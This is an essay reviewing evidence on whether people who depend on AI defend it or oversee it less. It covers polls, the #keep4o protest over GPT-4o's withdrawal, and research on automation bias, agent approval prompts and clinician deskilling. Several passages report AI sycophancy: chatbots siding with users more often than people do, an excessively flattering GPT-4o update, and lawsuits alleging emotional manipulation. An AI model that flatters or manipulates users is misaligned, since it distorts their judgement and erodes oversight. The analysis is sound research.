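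People who know more about AI tend to want more regulation of it. The Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge of what current AI can do, and found that those with high scores were the most likely to support strong rules. People who said they were frequent users or experts had views closer to those of people with low scores. The Institute is a campaign group with an interest in this result, but academic research in seven countries, described below, also found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it.

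### Two years of rising use

Americans have not warmed to AI as it has spread, though we might expect them to if using AI made people defend it. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 percent in late 2024 to 72 percent in the summer of 2026. Over the same period, the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46 percent, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. By then, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

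Other pollsters have found much the same. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question slightly. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent thought too slowly. A later survey (Pew Research Center, 2026) found 52 percent of adults more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative.

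Gottfried and colleagues report that young adults stand out for their use of AI, yet 48 percent of people under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Young adults may have more to lose, since many are just starting careers that AI could change.

These trends count against the simple claim that more use leads to more approval, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. Much else changed between 2024 and 2026, including how much people heard about AI and its failures, and anger might have risen even further if use hadn't grown. The mix of users also changed. Early users were probably keener on AI than those who began in 2026 because their employer or friends expected it, so the average opinion among users could fall without anyone changing their mind.

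Politics has clearly affected these opinions. In late 2024, the Rutgers researchers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, with a Republican president in office, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. The parties' relative dependence on AI can't have changed much in that time. The reversal fits what Valdes, Liu and colleagues found, that people at both ends of the political spectrum justify the system more when their own side is in power.

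Although Republicans had become more confident in AI, the Rutgers researchers found that 57 percent of them still wanted it strictly regulated, as did 62 percent of Democrats.

### Seven other electorates

Most of these surveys are American, and people elsewhere live under different rules and governments. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In all seven countries, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and weakest in India and South Africa.

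Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which they showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Overall, people also preferred government control to company control, though Brazilians slightly preferred company control, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

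Respondents' trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with their support for regulation. This does not support the proposed chain from dependence to weaker oversight, in which people who see a system as legitimate let oversight of it weaken. Trusting the firms behind AI is close to seeing AI itself as legitimate, but not quite the same.

The other is that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This is consistent with self-interest, since a patient whose treatment depends on an AI system has more reason than a bystander to want it safe. But people can also expect AI to affect them because it threatens their job, even if they don't need it for anything, and the analysis did not include how much people used AI.

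### Enthusiasts choose to use AI

These comparisons can't show whether using AI changes people's minds, because people mostly decide for themselves whether to use it. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and the next most common reasons were worries about privacy and accuracy. So some people don't use chatbots because they were already sceptical of them.

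British data suggest the same. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed government surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used AI. About 21 percent of men and 16 percent of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. Perceived risk to society was among the strongest predictors of whether women used AI. The researchers also matched similar people across the two years and found that optimism about AI's effect on society went with larger increases in use, especially among women. The surveys did not follow the same people over time, so this doesn't prove that attitudes come first, but it makes that explanation more plausible.

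An invented example shows how easily this could produce Annenberg's results. Suppose using AI never changes anyone's opinion. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are enthusiasts, and half of them want more regulation. Three-quarters of the other 800 want more. If 160 of the enthusiasts and 180 of the others become heavy users, 63 percent of heavy users will want more regulation, compared with 73 percent of everyone else. That gap is as large as any Annenberg found on this question, and it comes entirely from who chose to use AI heavily.

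The opposite error is also possible, because some worried people may use AI heavily for fear of falling behind at work. This would lower average support for AI among heavy users and hide any tendency for use to make people more favourable to it.

Annenberg also asked how often people used AI, not whether they needed it. Its light users might include a small business owner who uses AI only a few times a month but relies on it for accounts she no longer knows how to do herself. System justification theory's prediction is about people like her, and none of these surveys can identify them. If a few dependent people did want less oversight, their answers would barely change the average.

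### Asking the same people again

Panel studies survey the same people more than once, so they can show whether people's opinions change as their use of AI does. Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people twice, but its report gives only averages. The share of this group who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. The share of adults who used AI heavily fell from 38 to 34 percent. Annenberg could test whether using AI more makes people want less oversight by comparing people who took up AI between the surveys with those who gave it up.

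In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after an experiment those adults had taken part in during the summer of 2024. They measured problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives. People who had been more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for practical help, entertainment, company or escape, reported more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties explained more of this link than how often people used AI.

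This is another reason not to judge dependence by frequency of use, but we can't learn from it whether dependent people defend AI. The researchers were trying to predict problematic use, not to test whether such use changes people's opinions of AI or of regulation. Their measure would also miss someone who can't do her job without AI but easily stops using it in the evening.

In the original experiment, researchers asked 89 people to use an AI chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, and left 60 others to carry on as normal. The chatbot users became more attached to it, but neither group became measurably more dependent on AI. Five weeks of daily conversation, much of it about personal struggles and stress, was apparently not enough to make people feel they needed it. An experiment that assigns people to use AI for an afternoon is therefore unlikely to test what happens when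 they depend on it.

### Giving people AI at random

Enthusiasts are more likely to choose to use AI, but experiments can avoid this problem by assigning it at random. The experiment most relevant to regulation is *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025). It put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools, such as a chat assistant or a feature that suggested replies. Participants answered the same seven questions about AI on social media before and after the discussions.

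Comfort with AI on social media rose 0.41 points more on a five-point scale among people who had the chat assistant than among people without AI (*p* < .001). People with the assistant also became more inclined to think AI-generated content is accurate (0.26 points, *p* = .01). But their support for regulating AI stayed the same (a difference of −0.003 points from the group without AI, 95 percent confidence interval −0.24 to 0.24). None of the other tools significantly changed support for regulation either.

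Half an hour with a helpful assistant made people like AI more without making them want less regulation of it. The study could have missed a small effect, since the interval includes a drop of up to a quarter of a point. The question was also easy to agree with, because it asked whether AI should be regulated "to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use". Asking about a specific rule that would have slowed down or removed the assistant would have been a harder test. Thirty minutes of talking about oats was also too little use for anyone to come to depend on the assistant.

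Longer experiments have measured other attitudes. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers instructed people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal matters, some had to avoid them, and others could talk about anything. Emotional support made up 43 percent of conversations among people assigned personal topics and about 10 percent among those free to choose. The researchers found that receiving emotional support from AI moved people's later preferences towards AI, even when they had not chosen it. This shift might make AI harder for them to give up.

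*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it. This happened with every version of the chatbot tested. Since everyone in both studies used a chatbot, neither can show what would have happened to people who used none. The studies also measured how people felt about a chatbot, and someone can feel close to one and still want the government to inspect the company that makes it.

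### People whose jobs require AI

People who use AI because they have to may be the most useful for testing the theory. Thirty-one percent of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said that their job required it. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the survey's leaders, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Workers who use it only because their employer expects it are less likely to be enthusiasts. They also can't easily stop, since they might have to find another job, so their situation is closer than other users' to the inescapability that Laurin and her colleagues tried to create with texts about emigration.

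System justification theory predicts that workers who are required to use AI will think better of it, and perhaps be more satisfied with existing rules, than people who use it just as often by choice. Reactance theory predicts the opposite, at least while the workers think the requirement might be reversed. The Rutgers summary doesn't report the two groups' opinions separately, but the survey should be large enough to compare them. Even if only half of the 5,154 people surveyed had jobs, about 800 would be required to use AI, and another 300 or so would use it at work by choice.

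In Annenberg's spring survey, about 42 percent of employed heavy users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with about 39 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. These differences are well within the margin of error. If heavy use led workers to see AI as benign, heavy users should have been less worried than the rest. This is only a hint, though, because heavy users at work include both people who chose AI and people who had no say, and because fear of losing a job may be too concrete for anyone to explain away.

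Comparing people who have to use AI with those who choose to could still be misleading. Employers who require it may be unusual, since many may be technology companies whose staff already liked AI, and workers who hated the requirement may have left. To avoid these problems, a large employer could introduce a compulsory AI system in some departments six months before others, in random order. Researchers could then survey everyone anonymously, including those who resigned, and ask whether they would support an outside inspector with the power to switch the system off.

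## What do users defend when an AI model they rely on is withdrawn?

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the users who protested mostly defended the model and attacked the company. Many of them said they needed this particular model, whereas surveys of how often people use AI can't identify who needs it. The protest is therefore closer than those surveys to the situation that system justification theory describes. However, people who join a campaign may differ from others who relied on the model just as much.

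### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to newer models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

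In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch from the user's chosen model to another when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Campaigners demanded an end to this "routing" too. In November, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But on 29 January 2026 the company said it would remove the model on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision. It explained that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

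The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model was withdrawn, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 量子位. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model. Some campaigners had reduced their demands by then. They asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access was due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

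### What the protesters wrote

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, two researchers read and categorized 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend, and 13 percent described practical reliance on it, such as a business built around it. About 6 percent did both. More than half of the posts fit none of the ten categories.

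One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". For this user, switching to another company's model would not have helped. Few people wrote about moving to another service. The study suggests this was because they saw the companion as part of the model, so they could only try to make OpenAI bring it back.

Posts with phrases about losing a choice were more likely than other posts to demand rights (28 percent compared with 15 percent), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This fits reactance theory, the idea that people push back when a freedom is taken from them. Among posts with words like "forced", 52 percent demanded rights, but there were only 31 such posts.

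Wu's analysis is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, apply them. Nearly half of the posts that were clear enough to classify made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
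| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves, including through routing and safety measures | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted, deluded or fake | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or let people run it themselves | 4% |

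Each post could count toward up to three demands. Wu has not yet reported how reliably the model sorted the demands, so small differences between the rows mean little. In a test on 200 posts, a human coder and a majority of five AI models agreed moderately well on the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o.

Neither analysis can show how common these views were among people who relied on GPT-4o. Users who moved to GPT-5 without complaint, or whom GPT-4o had harmed, had no reason to post under #keep4o. A few people also wrote much of the material. In the smaller study, ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts.

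Campaigners object that the 0.1 percent figure counts free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. But if ChatGPT had about 800 million users, as the campaigners say, 0.1 percent would still be 800,000 people a day. Even if everyone who signed the petition was among them, they would make up only 3 percent of the group. The posts are good evidence that some users defended the model strongly, and of what they said in its defence, but not of what the other 97 percent thought.

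### The model, its character and its maker

Many protesters were defending GPT-4o's character as well as their access to it. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. This explains why people who could still select GPT-4o from the menu were angry that their emotional messages might be routed to a different model.

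Users who protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o criticized OpenAI rather than defending it. In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement accuses the company of deceiving its subscribers, demands a signed apology and threatens a mass cancellation. A few users were more forgiving, and one offered to forgive OpenAI if it kept GPT-4o forever. Wu's list of demands has no category for supporting the company, so it might miss some goodwill, but the most common demand was for OpenAI to be held accountable.

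If the system is OpenAI, the protest is the opposite of what system justification theory predicts for dependent users. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that these users weren't stuck with OpenAI, since they could cancel their subscriptions, and that the company had just taken away the thing they depended on. Even so, the protest doesn't support the theory.

The protest fits the theory better if "the system" means AI in general. People who blame one company can keep their faith in the technology, and the press release calls GPT-4o a "breakthrough in digital accessibility". But simpler explanations fit at least as well. People who have lost a friend, or a tool their business needs, have reason enough to want it back and to be angry with the company that withdrew it.

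Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found that people resist a restriction while it might still fail, but rationalise it once it is certain. The protesters had won in August, so they had reason to hope they could win again in February. Posting peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined. Some users may have come to think that OpenAI was right, as the theory predicts, but others may have given up or found another model they liked. All three groups would stop posting, so the decline alone doesn't show that users rationalised the retirement.

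### Reports of harm

The protest most resembles system justification in how campaigners responded to evidence that GPT-4o was harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model excessively flattering. Families began suing the company that August, and 量子位 reports that seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Entrepreneur reports that several wrongful death lawsuits mention the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer models.

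In its press release, the movement "strongly rejects" descriptions of the model as excessively flattering or emotionally dangerous, and treats talk of "AI psychosis" as a way to discredit users. As evidence, it cites its own survey of 604 people, in which only 1 percent reported that their social lives had got worse. But a survey by campaigners is likely to reach people who want the model back and miss the families who were suing.

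The press release also misuses the study of the August posts, claiming that users deprived of choice are twice as likely to join the protest. The researchers compared posts that were already part of the protest, and found only that some were more likely to use the language of rights. People with a belief to protect might treat evidence this way, but campaigners often exaggerate evidence that helps them, whether or not they depend on what they are defending.

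Campaigners also attacked critics, some of whom had attacked them first. One OpenAI employee wrote publicly that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it "dies soon". Wu is right to count objections to being called addicted or deluded as a separate demand, because a user can resent the insult and still accept that the model harmed someone else.

### Safeguards and oversight

Many users wanted fewer safeguards on the model, and the press release asks for a "Safety Waiver". According to the press release, routing made GPT-4o harder or impossible to use for 79 percent of survey respondents who relied on it as an accessibility aid, many of them neurodivergent or disabled. It also says these users often avoided the model during a crisis because they found the interventions disempowering. If so, the safeguard was failing some of the people it was meant to protect, and they had good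 reason to oppose it.

Wu's data suggest that frustration with the replies explains much of this opposition. Of the posts that objected to changes in the model's behaviour, 39 percent said that the alternatives were not as good, and 30 percent mentioned style or quality. But the category combines safety measures with other changes, so the data don't show how many people objected to safety measures in particular.

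The same movement wanted more oversight of OpenAI, and asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, and a Senate committee to investigate the company. People who were simply defending the status quo would be unlikely to ask for investigations. But the movement wanted them to cover how OpenAI had treated its customers, not whether GPT-4o was safe.

Publishing the weights would weaken oversight the most. Once people have their own copies of a model, its maker can no longer withdraw it from them or make them use new safeguards. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group argued that publication was justified because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover the effects of long conversations on users, which are the subject of the lawsuits. But few protesters seem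 to have cared much about publication. A petition for OpenAI to release the weights for research had only 472 signatures by October.

Users can therefore obstruct oversight of a model without trusting the company that runs it. If OpenAI had wanted to withdraw GPT-4o for safety reasons in August 2025, the protest would have given it a commercial reason to wait. The proposed explanation is that dependence weakens oversight by making people see the company as legitimate, but people who thought OpenAI illegitimate still pressed it to keep a disputed model running.

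### Earlier losses of AI companions

Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, had reacted similarly before the GPT-4o protests. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* describes research in which users experienced this as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. As with routing, the app still existed but the companion had changed, and users blamed the company.

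When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, users' reactions depended on what they thought their companion was. Some tried to recreate its personality on another service, while those who thought it could exist only on Soulmate saw the loss as irreversible and grieved as if for a death. How hard it is to leave an app therefore depends partly on what users believe about their companion, and a company could make leaving easier by letting them take their chat history and settings to another service.

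These older cases involved apps built for companionship, so their users probably formed stronger attachments than most people who use a chatbot at work. The cases are also better evidence about grief than about scrutiny, because someone can mourn a companion without denying that it was bad for other people.

### Trusting a chatbot that agrees

Users might also think highly of a chatbot because it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them on average.

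The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

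People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. They rated the quality of its responses 9 percent higher, trusted its competence 8 percent more and its morals 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The first experiment found similar increases in trust and the same increase in willingness to use the chatbot again.

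None of these people depended on the chatbot, and a single conversation gave them little reason to justify it. They may simply have believed that they had handled a quarrel well and inferred that a chatbot that agreed had good judgement. Participants were also about as likely to call the agreeable chatbot objective or fair as they were the critical one, so many probably didn't realise it was flattering them.

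People who like a chatbot's answers may return to it, and over time some may come to depend on it. A survey could then find that dependent users think better of AI, the same pattern that system justification would produce, even though their approval came before their dependence. Milton and colleagues found a hint of this among young adults. Those who called themselves dependent typically rated the influence of a chatbot's validation or support on their use at 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others.

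The critical chatbot in the experiments had instructions to treat the user's conduct as "morally unacceptable", and no group talked to a neutral one, so people may have been punishing the critical chatbot as much as rewarding the agreeable one. The researchers also measured only intentions after one session, not whether anyone came back or became dependent, despite the paper's title.

Agreement probably doesn't fully explain the loyalty to GPT-4o either. GPT-5 was also among the 11 models, yet many users found it cold. Warmth may have an effect of its own. In the first experiment, a friendlier tone affected how moral people thought the AI was, but not their opinion of the dispute.

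If the radiologist dismissed a report that the hospital's diagnostic system had missed tumours, flattery would be a less likely explanation for her loyalty, because the system reads scans and doesn't comment on her behaviour.

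## Do people check an AI system less as they come to rely on it?

People often check an AI system less once it has been right many times, even if they don't want to defend it. Most of the evidence suggests that operators miss errors because checking takes effort and rarely finds anything. This problem should be easier to fix than loyalty to the system, though the remedies researchers have tested have been only partly effective.

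### When checking stops paying

Automation bias takes two forms. An operator makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine didn't flag it, and an error of commission when she follows the machine's wrong advice. Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

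Suppose the hospital's system misses something in one scan out of 200. In her first week with it, the radiologist re-reads every scan and finds almost no mistakes. She also has biopsies to do and worried patients to call, where her attention makes a visible difference, so she starts to glance at the scans the system marks as clear instead of re-reading them. Weeks later the system misses a tumour, and on her screen that scan looks like all the others. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes research by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed 55 percent of the events it failed to flag.

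Checking less isn't always a mistake. To find out what a check saves on average, multiply the error rate by the chance that the check finds the error and by the cost of missing it. The check is worth making if it saves more than it costs. In this invented example, re-reading a scan takes $10 of the radiologist's time and catches 80 percent of the system's misses:

| How often the system misses something | Cost of a miss | Average saving per check | Worth $10? |
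|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scan in 200 | $500 | $2 | No |
| 1 scan in 200 | $100,000 | $400 | Yes |
| 1 scan in 2,000 | $100,000 | $40 | Yes |
| 1 scan in 20,000 | $100,000 | $4 | No |

The radiologist can reasonably skip the check if a miss does little harm or the system hardly ever fails. But if the system misses a tumour in one scan out of 2,000, she should keep checking, even though it will feel pointless because she will re-read about 2,500 scans for every miss she catches.

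The radiologist also has an incentive to stop checking too early, because she bears the cost of each check while the patient bears most of the cost of a missed tumour. Suppose a missed tumour costs her only $1,000 on average, because most are discovered years later and nobody traces them back to her. If the system misses a tumour in one scan in 200, each check costs her $10 and saves her an average of $4, although the total saving, including the patient's, is $400.

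Her experience of the system can also mislead her. If the system makes an average of one miss per 200 scans, about one radiologist in seven would see 400 correct results in a row by chance. A radiologist who had stopped re-reading scans wouldn't notice any misses, however many there were. Occasional checks are therefore more useful than the table suggests, because the hospital can use them to estimate how often the system fails.

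Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI system in roughly this way, by weighing the effort against the benefits. In one of their experiments, 114 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when a correct answer paid more.

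### Programmers and their agents

Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so much of their work is checking what the agents do. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking carefully, since most of the commands were probably safe.

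Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

It looks as if people became less vigilant with repetition, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the group that saw the command later may have contained more people who click through everything quickly. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

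Users were much choosier about plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code submitted for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command and has more effect on what the user gets, so this fits the idea that people check where checking is useful.

Experienced users also give the agent more freedom. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But experienced users didn't intervene less often. A programmer who watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong may catch more than one who approves every step without reading it. Anthropic's account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes trust building gradually but adds that some users may just have been changing a default setting they didn't like.

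*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers catch mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people each used an AI agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the test covered only basic functions.

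Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39 percent. When they missed one, they were usually confident that their program met all the requirements, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The five-minute difference is a rough estimate of the time a proper check adds, although participants probably spent some of it on repairs.

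In a study with 36 participants, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. But people who often delegated work to AI agents did about as well as people who rarely did. If relying on agents made people check less, the frequent users should have missed more defects. However, the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

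### Adopting a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast this with using a tool for one step of a problem, as someone might use a calculator while still deciding what to calculate.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The correct answer is five minutes, and the tempting one is 100. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot if they wished. For each puzzle, the researchers secretly and randomly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting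 one.

People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. This figure overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because people working alone also got most of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. People got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right when working alone and 31.5 percent when the chatbot available to them was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles. If it had no effect on the rest, roughly a quarter of the wrong answers it gave replaced an answer people would otherwise have got right.

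People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer as people with average trust. This supports part of the proposed chain from dependence to weaker oversight, in which people who think well of a system scrutinise it less. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so people who had just relied on the chatbot may have reported more trust to justify it. People can also trust a chatbot because it has served them well, without wanting to protect it.

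In a second experiment with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. This group solved fewer puzzles, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 percent versus 75 percent). Lack of time may therefore matter less than it seems to when a radiologist accepts a clean result at the end of a long shift, although a few minutes of hurry may not affect people the way ten hours of work does.

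In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw warns that puzzles aren't "a complete map of AI use in the wild" and says that surrendering can be sensible when the AI is good. Participants knew little about the chatbot's record on these puzzles, and a wrong answer had almost no consequences for them. A professional has more experience, more at stake and often a legal duty to check.

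### Doctors and judges

Professionals also follow wrong advice from AI systems. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice from an AI system helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The article also reports that junior and non-specialist staff are more likely to agree with wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Both findings are consistent with people checking less when checking takes more effort, and it takes the most effort for those who know the subject least.

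In a real clinic, doctors seem to have kept more of their independence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which only some doctors had help from a chatbot. The researchers tested whether they could tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, since doctors who copied the chatbot should have written differently. They did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

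Doctors can also ignore an AI system that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Today's models are far more capable, and doctors are more used to them, so the result may no longer hold. But it shows that having access to AI doesn't by itself make professionals defer to it.

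In law, the evidence comes more from incidents than experiments. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, describes a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotes and cited a case that apparently never existed. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that European rules requiring human oversight of high-risk AI may have little practical effect if lawyers and judges accept its output without real scrutiny. One withdrawn opinion doesn't show how often that happens. Courts at least have opposing lawyers with a reason to look up every citation, whereas patients usually can't interpret their own scans.

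### Losing the ability to check

People who let a machine do their work may gradually lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes using AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), with direct evidence of skill loss.

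Researchers studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures, compared with 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months afterwards. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the decline.

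A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of procedures beforehand, 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent afterwards. Experienced doctors stayed at about 27 or 28 percent throughout.

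The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, an odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower ratio means that doctors found less after using AI. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian data fit poorly with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss would fit both studies. The software made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

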